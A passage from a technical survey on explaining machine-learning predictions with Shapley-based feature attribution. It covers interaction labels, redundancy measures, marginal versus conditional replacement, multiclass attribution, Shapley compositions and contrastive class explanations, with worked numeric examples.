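| Feature 1 in the AND | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | gated |
| Feature 2 in the AND | −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | amplified |

For feature 1, only $C$ differs between the two models. In the OR, the other feature raises the output just as feature 1 would have, while in the AND, the other feature lowers the output. Feature 2 in the AND is amplified because its low value reduces the output more when feature 1 is active.

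The rules also distinguish the four small models in which both features have a Shapley value of 1. The features are standalone in the sum, amplified in the AND, redundant in the OR and reversed in the sickness score.

### How well the labels work

To make the labels less sensitive to sampling, Oh resamples the background rows 300 times and reports the most frequent label, with its frequency as a measure of confidence. On simulated data, the labels for trained models matched those for the true function 95% of the time. When the threshold $\tau$ was a tenth as large, agreement fell to between 60% and 70%, so an explanation should state the threshold.

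Labels based on the sign and size of k-SII scores never distinguished redundant from gated features, whereas Oh's method correctly labeled 74% of the redundant cases and 76% of the gated ones. But when Oh applied the method's rules to k-SII scores, using the total attribution of the remaining features in place of $C$, overall accuracy was 88% to 91%, slightly above the original method's 86% to 88%. Software that already computes Shapley interactions could therefore add the labels without running the model on new inputs.

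Oh's method is slightly worse than k-SII at finding which pairs of features interact. Among its top-scoring pairs, 86% to 91% were true interactions, compared with 94% to 95% for k-SII. Its labels describe how a feature relates to all the others together, so identifying the specific feature it relates to requires a separate pair score.

Oh also tested random forests on four real datasets. When two features had SHAP values of the same sign and within 10% of each other, their labels differed in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset. For example, alcohol content had a SHAP value of 0.170 for one wine and 0.175 for another, but its interaction effect was 0.008 for the first (standalone) and 0.078 for the second (amplified). These figures exclude inactive features and uncertain labels, which made up three quarters of the entries. On the remaining entries, a classifier given only the SHAP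 value predicted the label correctly 37% of the time, compared with 47% for always choosing the most common label.

In a model of medical insurance charges, the standalone effect of smoking was about $18,800 for smokers. The interaction added about $7,200 on average for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and subtracted about $8,800 for those below 30. Smoking therefore raised the predicted charge by roughly $26,000 in the first group and $10,000 in the second. The interaction is negative below 30 because it measures the departure from an average over people of all weights, not because smoking lowers anyone's predicted charge. Oh checked the combined effects by switching each person's smoking status in the model, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.96.

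These results show that the labels contain information that a SHAP value lacks. Oh did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether the labels help people.

### Redundancy in one direction

Redundancy need not be mutual. Suppose a model outputs 3 whenever feature 1 is present, 1 when only feature 2 is present, and 0 otherwise. Adding feature 2 when feature 1 is present changes nothing, but adding feature 1 when feature 2 is present raises the output by 2. The pair's dividend is −1, which doesn't show which feature is redundant, and Oh's rules label both features redundant.

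Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations of Black-Box Models Based on Directional Feature Interactions*, score each direction separately. Their score for feature $i$ given feature $j$ is the Shapley formula restricted to subsets that already contain $j$:

$$E_{ij} = \sum_{\substack{S \ni j \\ i \notin S}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In the example, $E_{21} = 0$ and $E_{12} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 1$. Feature $i$ is directionally redundant with respect to $j$ if $E_{ij} = 0$, and the two are mutually redundant if $E_{ji} = 0$ as well.

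Masoomi and colleagues explain why a network rates the sentence "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful" as negative. SHAP gives large scores to "worst", "awful" and "surprisingly", and "surprisingly" pushes the rating towards positive. The directional scores show that "surprisingly" has no influence once "worst" is present, while "worst" keeps its influence when "surprisingly" is present. "Worst" and "awful" are mutually redundant.

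If adding a feature never lowers $v$, redundancy is transitive. For example, if "bad" is interchangeable with "awful", and "awful" with "terrible", then "bad" is interchangeable with "terrible", so an explanation can report all three as a group. If adding a feature can lower $v$, $E_{ij}$ can be zero because positive and negative contributions cancel, even though feature $i$ still matters.

To test the groups, Masoomi and colleagues masked random features until only one was left in each group. This hardly changed the models' accuracy, whereas features in groups found with symmetric interaction scores were less interchangeable. They also masked the directionally redundant features on seven datasets, and accuracy stayed between 95% and 100%. Masking the other features reduced it to between 13% and 82%.

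This second comparison is less convincing than it looks, because on six of the datasets the redundant features were the smaller group. For film reviews they made up only 3.5% of the features, so masking them removed very little. The handwritten digits are a better test. Masking the redundant 78% of their features left accuracy at 100%, while masking the other 22% cut it to 13%.

### Synergy, redundancy and independence

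Directional scores describe one prediction. For a whole dataset, Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, divide each feature's importance into three shares that add up to 100%. They collect feature $i$'s SHAP values for all cases in a vector $p_i$, and its SHAP interaction values with feature $j$ in a vector $p_{ij}$. Synergy is the share of $p_i$ that lies along $p_{ij}$:

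$$S_{ij} = \frac{\langle p_i, p_{ij} \rangle^2}{\|p_i\|^2\,\|p_{ij}\|^2}$$

They then remove the synergistic part from both features' vectors. Redundancy is the part of feature $i$'s remainder that lies along feature $j$'s remainder, measured as a share of $p_i$, and independence is what is left.

This distinguishes the two earlier models that had identical bar charts when each feature was −1 or 1 with equal probability. The two features are 100% synergistic with each other in the product $x_1x_2$ and 100% independent in $(x_1 + x_2)/2$.

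The shares can also differ by direction. In a test by Ittner and colleagues, the model multiplies a function of $x_1$ by a function of the average of $x_2$ and $x_3$, which are copies of each other. $x_1$ is 100% synergistic with $x_2$, but $x_2$ is only 79% synergistic with $x_1$, because $x_3$ supplies the same information as $x_2$. $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 100% redundant with each other.

But the shares don't distinguish an AND from an OR. If two independent features are each active half the time, both models give 20% synergy, 80% independence and no redundancy, because squaring discards the sign of the interaction. Oh calls two active features in an OR redundant because either alone is enough to activate the output. Ittner and colleagues instead call features redundant when their attributions rise and fall together across the data. The table applies the three approaches to two pairs of features.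 Its directional scores are computed so that a remaining feature can provide information about a removed one.

| Approach | Exact copies that the model adds | Independent features in an OR, both active |
|---|---|---|
| Six labels | standalone | redundant |
| Shares of importance | 100% redundant | 20% synergy, 80% independence |
| Directional scores | mutually redundant | mutually redundant |

### Interaction in the model, dependence in the data

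The approaches disagree because they respond differently to interaction in the model and to dependence in the data. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that knowing the predictive power of every subset of features is not always enough to distinguish interaction from dependence. Predictive power here means the variance in the target explained by the best prediction from those features.

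In one example, doing homework and studying each add 4 points to a student's exam score. Half the students do the homework, half study, and 75% do both or neither. Each feature alone explains a variance of 9, but together they explain only 12, which is 6 less than the sum. This shortfall comes entirely from the dependence between the features, since each partly predicts the other.

Now suppose students get 8 points for doing either and no more for doing both. Each feature still explains 9, and together they explain 15, which is 3 less than the sum of the two. This shortfall combines the same loss of 6 from dependence with a gain of 3 from the interaction. With other numbers the two effects cancel exactly, and the features look as if they neither interact nor overlap.

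König and colleagues separate the effects by fitting the best model that adds a function of one group of features to a function of the rest. The part this model cannot reproduce is the pure interaction, and the variance of that part is the gain. In the OR version of the exam, the best additive model gives 4 points for each activity plus a constant, and the remainder has a variance of 3.

Dependence between features can also look like synergy. Suppose homework adds 4 points to a student's score and a review session adds 2, but students who did the homework tend to skip the session. If those who attend and those who don't both average 3 points, attendance alone explains none of the variance in scores. Homework alone explains 2.25 of the variance and the two together explain 3, which is more than the sum of what each explains alone, even though their effects on the score are additive.

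König and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on 6,496 wines. Residual sugar mattered mostly in combination with density, because the two rise together but have opposite effects on quality. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors by itself, yet leaving it out made the predictions almost no worse. Their method measures how useful features are for predicting a target, so it cannot explain why a particular model rated a particular wine highly.

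### Marginal and conditional replacement

Marginal replacement draws values for removed features from the data without regard to the remaining features, while conditional replacement draws them from cases that match the remaining features. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, but their practical approximation uses marginal replacement. Under conditional replacement, correlation alone can create an interaction in an additive model, as it did for the sum of two copied features.

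Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, derive the size of this interaction for a linear model. Take $x_1 + x_2$, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and explain the input (1, 1):

| Replacement | Dividend of each feature | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0 |
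| Conditional | $1 + \rho$ | $-2\rho$ |

An interaction that appears under conditional replacement but vanishes under marginal replacement comes from the data. In a simulation with four features and a correlation of 0.9, Fumagalli and colleagues found that, under conditional replacement, a feature the model did not use had as large a standalone effect as the features it used.

Marginal replacement is flawed in a different way because it can pair a tall person's height with a toddler's weight, and the model's output for such an input may be arbitrary. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper describing software for conditional Shapley values, marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another.

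Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model of mortality without body-mass index. Marginal values gave the index no credit, but conditional values gave it some because it correlates with waist circumference and other features. That credit would mislead a patient who asks what the model used, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a protected characteristic through other features.

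Chen and colleagues favour marginal values for loan applicants. They ranked each applicant's features and set the top ones to their averages, which lowered the predicted risk of default much more when the ranking used marginal values. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly the change in the prediction from setting that feature to its average.

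The other experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, which tends to put weight on only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values spread credit across the group, so they recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. Marginal values had a similar effect when the model itself spread weight over correlated genes, so someone searching for causes may do better to change the model than the explanation.

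The choice between marginal and conditional replacement also affects Oh's results. The rankings from conditional replacement had correlations of between 0.47 and 0.82 with the original marginal rankings. Oh recommends reporting both when features are strongly correlated.

### Excluding combinations that cannot occur

Conditional replacement requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that estimate affect the scores. But some dependencies are exact rules and need no estimate. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses these rules to exclude impossible inputs.

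One example is a 35-year-old whose loan application a model rejected. The data include both age and life stage, and each age belongs to exactly one life stage. Kernel SHAP ignores this rule, so it can combine the age of 35 with the life stage "older" from a 63-year-old. It ranks life stage as the main driver of the prediction, with a score of +0.23. RelShap sets life stage to "middle" whenever it keeps the age of 35, so the score for life stage falls to exactly zero and age ranks first.

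RelShap finds rules such as "age determines life stage" in the database's design, in the query that combined its tables, and in the data. Users can review the rules before applying them. In the terms of Masoomi and colleagues, life stage is directionally redundant with respect to age, because knowing someone's age is enough to determine their life stage. The reverse doesn't hold, since people of many ages share a life stage.

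Lee and colleagues tested the method on a function that depends only on age for possible inputs but adds an arbitrary amount for impossible ones. Kernel SHAP used impossible combinations in 31.8% of the feature subsets it evaluated, and it ranked life stage first more often as the arbitrary amount grew. A conditional method used them in 4.8% of subsets, and a method that keeps inputs close to the data used them in 5.1%. RelShap used none and always ranked age first.

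The test confirms that RelShap excludes what it is meant to exclude, but its scores may not show which features the model uses. Suppose a model uses only life stage. Under the rule, knowing either age or life stage is enough to produce the full output, so the two features receive equal credit. This would mislead someone checking whether the model uses age directly, while marginal replacement would give the right answer.

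On real datasets, between 64% and 93% of the subsets that standard methods evaluated broke at least one rule, depending on the method and on which rules Lee and colleagues enforced. In most settings, enforcing the rules changed the ranking in over half the cases by more than chance would explain. Lee and colleagues did not test whether people find the new explanations better, and they warn that rules inferred from a small dataset can be false. RelShap's option to trace rows back to the original tables has a similar weakness. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so keeping that age also fixes the applicant's employment status and total transactions. A second 35-year-old applicant could undo both inferences.

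## What separate lists for each class lose

So far, every score has described a single output. A classifier with several classes has a value function for each class, so an attribution method produces a table with a row for each feature and a column for each class. With 20 features and 10 classes, the table has 200 scores per input. Software usually shows only the column for one class, or adds up the absolute scores in each row into one overall list.

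### Three classes and two features

Suppose a classifier chooses between classes A, B and C, whose logits all start at 0. Feature 1 adds 2 to the logits of A and B. Feature 2 adds 1 to the logit of A and subtracts 1 from the logit of B. These effects add up, so they are also the Shapley values of the logits.

| | A | B | C | Sum of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
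| Feature 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Logit | 3 | 1 | 0 | |
| Probability | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | |

Feature 2 accounts for the model's entire preference for A over B, but feature 1 comes first in A's list, in B's list and in the overall list. Someone using these lists to explain that preference would naturally look at the wrong feature. A is about 7.4 times as likely as B with or without feature 1, but removing feature 2 instead makes them tie at 0.47. Feature 1 separates both A and B from C.

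A reader could see this by comparing the scores along each row, but not from A's column alone. The overall list doesn't show it either, because a feature that added 2 to A and subtracted 2 from B would have the same total of 4 as feature 1, even though it would separate the two classes strongly.

Explaining probabilities changes the order. The Shapley values are now:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
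| Feature 1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.24 |
| Feature 2 | 0.35 | −0.30 | −0.05 |

Feature 2 now ranks first in the lists for A and B. Each row adds up to zero, because a feature can make one class more likely only by making others less likely. Feature 1 multiplies the probabilities of A and B by the same factor, but it now scores twice as much for A as for B. A gains more only because feature 2 can make A more likely to begin with, yet the scores make it look as if feature 1 favours A.

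### A feature that raises every logit

Now add a third feature that raises all three logits by 5. The logits become 8, 6 and 5, and the probabilities stay exactly the same. Yet feature 3 has the highest score in every column and a total of 15 in the overall list. It would top all four lists without affecting any prediction. (Its scores for the probabilities are all zero.)

The example is artificial, but ordinary training does little to rule out such features. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, depends only on the probabilities. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that we can therefore change the logits' gradients arbitrarily, without changing the loss, by adding the same function of the input to every logit.

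Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, show how this can change the heat maps that explain image classifiers. They built two versions of a classifier's final layer that differ only by a fixed vector added to the weights of every class, so both give the same probabilities for every image. They combined pictures of different classes into a grid and measured what share of the positive attribution for one class fell on the picture of that class. The share was 65.7% for one version and 11.9% for the other. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes how subtracting the same amount from the weights of every class can also turn positive contributions negative, so that highlighted regions vanish from the heat map.

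These equivalent classifiers show what training permits, not what it usually produces, because the researchers constructed them. In another experiment, which is more informative about ordinary training, Gairola and colleagues trained some final layers with cross-entropy and others with binary cross-entropy, which judges each class separately and so penalises a shift common to all classes. The layers trained with binary cross-entropy consistently gave heat maps more concentrated on the right object, for several image models and attribution methods. This suggests that the problem is real, although the two objectives also differ in other ways.

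A simple partial remedy is to subtract each feature's average across classes. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proposes this for the weights of the final layer. In our example, feature 3 drops to zero for every class, feature 1 becomes (0.67, 0.67, −1.33), and feature 2 stays at (1, −1, 0). This removes the arbitrary shift, but feature 1 still has a positive score in A's list, and readers must compare it with B's score to see that it doesn't separate A from B.

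### Heat maps for different classes

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested how much heat maps change when the class changes. For each photograph, they made one map for the model's most likely class and another for the second most likely. They then calculated what share of the highest-scoring 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. This is a lenient standard, since two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5%.

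In tests on four convolutional networks and two datasets, most of five widely used methods in the Grad-CAM family failed to distinguish the classes, even when the classes were largely unrelated.

Overlap between heat maps can be correct, since a model may recognise two breeds of dog partly by the same ears, just as our classifier uses feature 1 for both A and B. The test doesn't show whether a heat map has missed a difference or the model relies on the same pixels for both classes. In either case, two nearly identical maps don't explain why one class scored higher than the other. Williamson and colleagues reduced the overlap by removing from a class's gradient the part shared with the classes the model most often confuses with it.

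Maps for different classes also need not overlap. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), a model gave a photograph of a sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The paper's method searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the probability of a class. It selected the white scoop at the bottom of the glass for ice cream and the brown drizzle over the top for chocolate sauce. This case is easy because each class has its own part of the picture. A choice between two possible labels for the same object is harder to explain.

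### Why the Shapley axioms keep classes separate

*Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that no attribution method can consider all the classes together and still satisfy the Shapley axioms. In the proof, $v(S)$ is a vector with one number for each output, and each feature gets a vector of scores. The only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the dummy axiom and linearity for these vectors is to compute the ordinary Shapley values separately for each output.

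The proof extends the one for a single output by breaking each dividend into one piece per output. Suppose one piece is a joint effect of features 1 and 2 that adds 6 to the logit of A and nothing to the others, which we can write as (6, 0, 0):

1. By the dummy axiom, every other feature gets (0, 0, 0).
2. By symmetry, features 1 and 2 get the same vector, because neither has any effect without the other.
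3. By efficiency, their two vectors add up to (6, 0, 0), so each is (3, 0, 0).

This leaves no way to give either feature a nonzero score for B or C. Scores of (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) would have the right total but would treat identical features differently. If both features got (3, 1, 0), the total would be (6, 2, 0), which is wrong for B. Linearity then requires the full attribution to be the sum of the attributions for the pieces, so no change in A's logit can affect a score for B.

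A method that mixes outputs must therefore give up an axiom. Biccari and colleagues say one could relax linearity, rank the outputs by preference, or require efficiency only for a weighted total of the outputs. If only the total over all classes had to be right, both features in the example could get (2, 1, 0). Their scores would still add up to 6, but part of the credit for raising A would appear under B, which seems undesirable.

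The theorem restricts only how we calculate the scores, so we can still show several columns and subtract one from another afterwards. It also takes the choice of outputs as given. In the experiment by Biccari and colleagues, a network uses blood measurements and other clinical data to predict a person's age, metabolic risk and sex. These are different quantities, so a separate list for each makes sense. A classifier's logits, however, matter only in comparison with one another. Feature 3 could top every list because we treated each logit as a separate quantity.

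### Shapley compositions

Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, solve this problem by choosing different outputs. They explain the logarithms of ratios between probabilities. The log-ratio of A to B is $\log(p_A/p_B) = f_A - f_B$, so anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Two such numbers are enough to describe the probabilities of three classes:

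$$z_1 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \log \frac{p_A}{p_B}, \qquad z_2 = \sqrt{\frac{2}{3}}\, \log \frac{\sqrt{p_A\, p_B}}{p_C}$$

The first log-ratio compares A with B, and the second compares the geometric mean of A and B with C. The constants in front ensure that lengths and angles don't depend on which classes we compare first. The method simulates removing features by averaging these log-ratios over replacement values. It then computes each feature's Shapley value for both log-ratios, and the two values are the coordinates of an arrow in a plane. Placed end to end, the features' arrows lead from the average prediction to the actual one.

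In our example, the arrows are:

| | A against B ($z_1$) | A and B against C ($z_2$) | As a composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 1.63 | (0.47, 0.47, 0.06) |
| Feature 2 | 1.41 | 0 | (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) |
| Feature 3 | 0 | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

The arrows for features 1 and 2 are at right angles, and feature 3 has no arrow. The last column shows each arrow converted back into three positive numbers that add up to 1, the feature's Shapley composition. We combine the compositions by multiplying them entry by entry and rescaling the result to add up to 1, which gives the model's prediction of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Feature 3 leaves the result unchanged because its three entries are equal.

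Noé and colleagues prove that Shapley compositions are the only attributions that satisfy linearity, symmetry and efficiency when we add and scale probability vectors in this way. This is consistent with the theorem of Biccari and colleagues, since each coordinate gets its own ordinary Shapley value. The definition of the coordinates combines the classes before any attribution.

We could get the same arrows by computing Shapley values for each logit and subtracting the average of each row, provided we remove features in the same way. The compositions therefore contain no information that the full table lacks. Their advantage is that they discard the arbitrary shift and show every class at once.

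Noé and colleagues apply the method to a classifier that identifies three species of iris from the length and width of their petals and sepals. For one flower classified as *versicolor*, the arrows for petal width and petal length were 1.27 and 1.02 long, compared with 0.36 and 0.28 for the two sepal measurements. An arrow's length measures how strongly the feature affects the whole prediction, so there is no need to add up absolute scores.

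When a feature's arrow is at right angles to the direction that favours a class, the feature doesn't change the ratio of that class's probability to the geometric mean of the others, but it can still change the probability itself. In our example, feature 2 is at right angles to the direction that favours C, yet on its own it lowers the probability of C from 0.33 to 0.24. The arrow for petal length was almost at right angles to the direction that favours *virginica*, but this doesn't quite support the conclusion of Noé and colleagues that petal length did not contribute to the probability of that species.

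Plotting also becomes harder with more classes, since ten classes need nine coordinates. For a classifier of handwritten digits, Noé and colleagues plot two coordinates at a time or show each composition as a bar chart. They present their examples as simple illustrations, and their estimation algorithm assumes the features are independent.

### Categorical Shapley values

Another way to explain the whole output is to measure how often a feature changes the predicted class, and from which class to which. *Explaining Multiclass Classifiers with Categorical Values* (Franceschi, Zor and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for a model that detects types of pneumonia in X-rays. *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) developed the theory.

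They treat the model's prediction as a random draw from its class probabilities. One way to make such a draw is to add random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and choose the class with the highest total. Each class is then chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

To measure the effect of a feature, the method makes one draw without it and one with it, using the same noise for both. Suppose the noise for A, B and C is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. With only feature 1 present, the logits are 2, 2 and 0, so the totals are 2.1, 2.6 and 0.3, and the draw is B. Adding feature 2 changes the totals to 3.1, 1.6 and 0.3, so the draw becomes A, which counts as one move from B to A. If the second draw used fresh noise, even a feature with no effect would sometimes appear to change the class, up to half the time in a model with two classes.

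The categorical Shapley value of a feature is the set of probabilities of all such moves, averaged over the noise and over the orders in which features can arrive. For our example, they are:

| Move | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B to A | 0 | 0.28 |
| C to A | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| C to B | 0.08 | 0 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.02 |
| Any change | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The table shows that feature 1 takes probability only from C, while feature 2 mostly moves it from B to A. Feature 3 would have zeros throughout.

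Franceschi and colleagues measure a feature's overall importance by the probability of any change. They criticise the sum of absolute scores for having no clear interpretation. For a classifier of irises, the two measures ranked the features differently for about 80% of the training examples, and in about a third of those cases they ranked different features first.

The probability of any change also reveals effects that cancel out in an ordinary Shapley value. In the XOR of two features, where both Shapley values are 0, each feature moves the output from 0 to 1 if it is added first and from 1 back to 0 if it is added second. Each move has a probability of one half, so the probability of any change is 1. This shows that the feature matters, but not which other feature it interacts with.

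We can recover the ordinary Shapley values from the moves. Feature 2 moves 0.28 from B to A and 0.07 from C to A, which adds up to its score of 0.35 for the probability of A. The theorem therefore still applies to the scores for each class, but not to the moves, because they belong to pairs of classes and don't satisfy linearity. They instead satisfy the rule that if a classifier chooses at random between two models, its move probabilities are the weighted average of theirs.

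However, this extra detail depends on the method of drawing a class. Franceschi and colleagues write that any method gives the same result if it reproduces the class probabilities exactly, but this is true only of the totals for each class, not of the individual moves. For example, we could lay the probabilities of A, B and C end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and choose the class where a random number falls. If we use the same random number before and after adding feature 1, the draw moves from B to A 11% of the time, because A's segment grows and pushes B's along the line. Gumbel noise avoids this, since a draw can move only to a class whose logit has risen by more than that of the class it leaves. Gumbel noise is a sensible choice, but an explanation should state that it was used.

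Franceschi and colleagues also apply the method to GPT-2, an early language model, to see how replacing "he" with "she" affects its completions of sentences such as "He works as a". Among about a hundred possible continuations, switching the pronoun changed the sampled continuation with probability 0.80. The most common change was from "pilot" to "nurse", with probability 0.29. Separate lists would show that "nurse" became more likely and "pilot" less likely, but not that "nurse" replaced "pilot".

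To test whether the moves are faithful to image models, they blacked out parts of an image in order of how strongly each part moved the prediction from a rival class to the chosen one. This shifted probability from the chosen class to the rival more effectively than ordering the parts by their Shapley values for either class alone. But they report the test for only two images, a handwritten 8 and a misclassified photograph of a desktop computer. They also didn't test the obvious alternative of ranking the parts by the difference between their Shapley values for the two classes.

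## Contrasts between classes and groups of classes

People who ask why a model chose one class often have another class in mind. A doctor may wonder why a system reported pneumonia rather than bronchitis, and evidence that fits both diseases equally well won't answer that question. Contrastive explanations answer the question "why P rather than Q?", where P is the target, the class we want to explain, and Q is the foil, the class we compare it with.

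The idea comes from research on how people explain events to one another. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) draws on this research and gives the example of a hiring decision, whose causes include the candidate's degree, her experience and the fact that she applied. If we ask why the company hired her rather than not hiring her, we can leave out the application, since she would have applied in either case. If we ask why it chose her over a rival with the same degree, we can leave out the degree too. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li et al., 2023) cites Tim Miller's survey of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which found that people prefer contrastive explanations. Jacovi and colleagues add that people tend to assume a foil when an explanation doesn't name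 one, and may assume the wrong one.

### Subtracting one class from another

The simplest contrastive attribution explains the margin, which is the target's logit minus the foil's. If $v_P$ and $v_Q$ are the value functions of the two logits, the margin's value function is $v_P - v_Q$. The Shapley value is linear, so

$$\phi_i(v_P - v_Q) = \phi_i(v_P) - \phi_i(v_Q)$$

We can therefore subtract one column of attributions from another without running the model again. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) states this result for the probabilities of a text classifier. It also holds for logits and for integrated gradients, provided both columns use the same feature-removal method or baseline. Logits suit a contrast between two classes better than probabilities do, because the margin between two logits doesn't depend on any third class. In the earlier three-class example, subtraction gives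 feature 1 a score of 0 and feature 2 the entire margin between A and B.

A classifier with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs of classes, and a full table of 1,000 signed columns contains the contrast for every pair. The usual ways of shortening the table lose this information. Suppose three features score 5, 4 and 1 for the target and 5, 4 and −1 for the foil. The third feature accounts for the whole margin of 2, but it ranks last in both columns, so keeping only the top two features makes the columns identical. Taking absolute values makes even the full columns identical.

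Even the full signed table doesn't contain interactions. Suppose the target's logit is $2 \cdot (x_1 \text{ AND } x_2)$ and the foil's is $x_1 + x_2$. When both features are present, each scores 1 for both classes, so both contrastive attributions are 0, even though removing either feature turns a tie into a lead of 1 for the foil. In the margin, each feature has a dividend of −1 and the pair has a dividend of 2, and these cancel in the Shapley values. Software that stores the signed table can use it to compare pairs of classes later, but it has to compute interactions separately.

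### One class against all the others

Sometimes the question is why the model chose the target rather than any other class. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare three ways of answering it. The mean contrast subtracts the average attribution for all the other classes, and the max contrast subtracts only the attribution for the strongest rival. Their own weighted contrast takes an average in which each rival $s$ counts in proportion to its probability:

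$$\phi_i^{\text{weighted}} = \phi_i^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\, \phi_i^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1 - p_t}$$

For gradients, this is the same as explaining the target's probability, up to a constant factor:

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Bigl(\nabla f_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla f_s\Bigr)$$

An explanation of a probability, unlike one of a logit, is therefore already contrastive. Wang and Wang complain that the two are often confused in research and software.

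In one example, a model gave a photograph of a black-footed albatross a probability of 0.22 for the correct species and 0.73 for northern fulmar. Blurring the pixels that count against "albatross" should raise its probability. Blurring the pixels chosen with an ordinary Grad-CAM heat map instead lowered it to below 0.05, because the scores for both species depended on the same parts of the bird. Blurring those chosen with the weighted contrast raised it to 0.84.

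Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments. They used bird photographs for which the model's second most probable class had a probability above 0.1, and compared only the top two classes. The second class had 29% of their combined probability on average. When they blurred everything except the regions that supported it, its share rose to 46% with ordinary Grad-CAM and 76% with the weighted contrast. The mean contrast gave almost the same heat maps as no contrast, because it spreads its weight over all the other classes, including the many to which the model gives almost no probability.

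These tests favour the weighted contrast because they measure changes in probability, and the weighted contrast is derived from the gradient of a probability. They show that it explains the choice between classes better than a logit does, but they do not show whether people find its heat maps easier to understand.

### Contrastive concept importance

A heat map shows where the evidence is, but not always what it is. If the map highlights a dog's head, the model might be responding to the ears, the fur or the shape of the nose. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, therefore contrast classes by visual concepts, which they extract automatically:

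1. Split the network near its end. The first part turns an image into a list of activations, and the second part turns the activations into logits.
2. Collect the activations for many images of the target class in a matrix $A$, and approximate it as $A \approx UW^\top$. Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the strength of every concept in one image. This is non-negative matrix factorisation: no entry of $U$ or $W$ can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another.
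3. For the image we want to explain, find the concept strengths $u$ that best reproduce its activations.
4. Rebuild the activations from these strengths and compute the margin $\hat M(u)$ between target and foil.
5. Apply integrated gradients to the margin, starting from an image with no concepts.

The score of concept $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = u_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat M(\alpha u)}{\partial u_i}\, d\alpha = T_i - F_i$$

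Here $T_i$ is the concept's attribution for the target's logit and $F_i$ is its attribution for the foil's logit. A positive score favours the target and a negative one favours the foil. Visser and colleagues take the activations from the network's penultimate layer. If only a linear layer follows, as in most image classifiers of this type, the logits are sums over the concepts. The concepts then don't interact, so scoring each one separately loses nothing.

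The two parts show how a concept produces its score. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Role of the concept | Target part $T_i$ | Foil part $F_i$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One-sided evidence | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Evidence for the target and against the foil | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Visser and colleagues applied the method to ResNet50, an image classifier, with ten concepts per class. They first compared beagles with English foxhounds, which the model often confuses. One concept that was important for "beagle" overall mattered much less for this pair, because it also raised the logit for "foxhound". Another had a strongly negative score, so it favoured "foxhound" even though it came from the beagle concepts. An ordinary list of important beagle features would have shown this second concept as evidence for "beagle".

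When the foil was instead the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the model confuses with beagles less often, more of the same concepts clearly favoured "beagle". This suggests that the foxhound is harder to tell from a beagle because much of the evidence for a beagle is evidence for any hound, so it cancels out in the margin.

To test the rankings, Visser and colleagues deleted the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes by removing the part of the image's activations that lay along those concepts. They then measured how far the margin moved in the predicted direction. The margin moved further than when they deleted random concepts. The contrastive ranking also beat an ordinary ranking for the target class, especially for concepts that favoured the foil.

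The contrastive ranking differs from the ordinary one in two ways. It includes the foil, and it uses integrated gradients instead of an unsigned measure based on variance. Ranking the concepts by $T_i$ alone would have shown how much of the improvement came from including the foil.

The method's main limitation is that each class has its own set of concepts. Concept 2 for beagles has no counterpart among the foxhound concepts, so we can't compare several classes in one table. If we reverse the question and switch to the foxhound concepts, the answer is no longer the original one with its signs flipped. Visser and colleagues suggest testing a shared set of concepts in future work.

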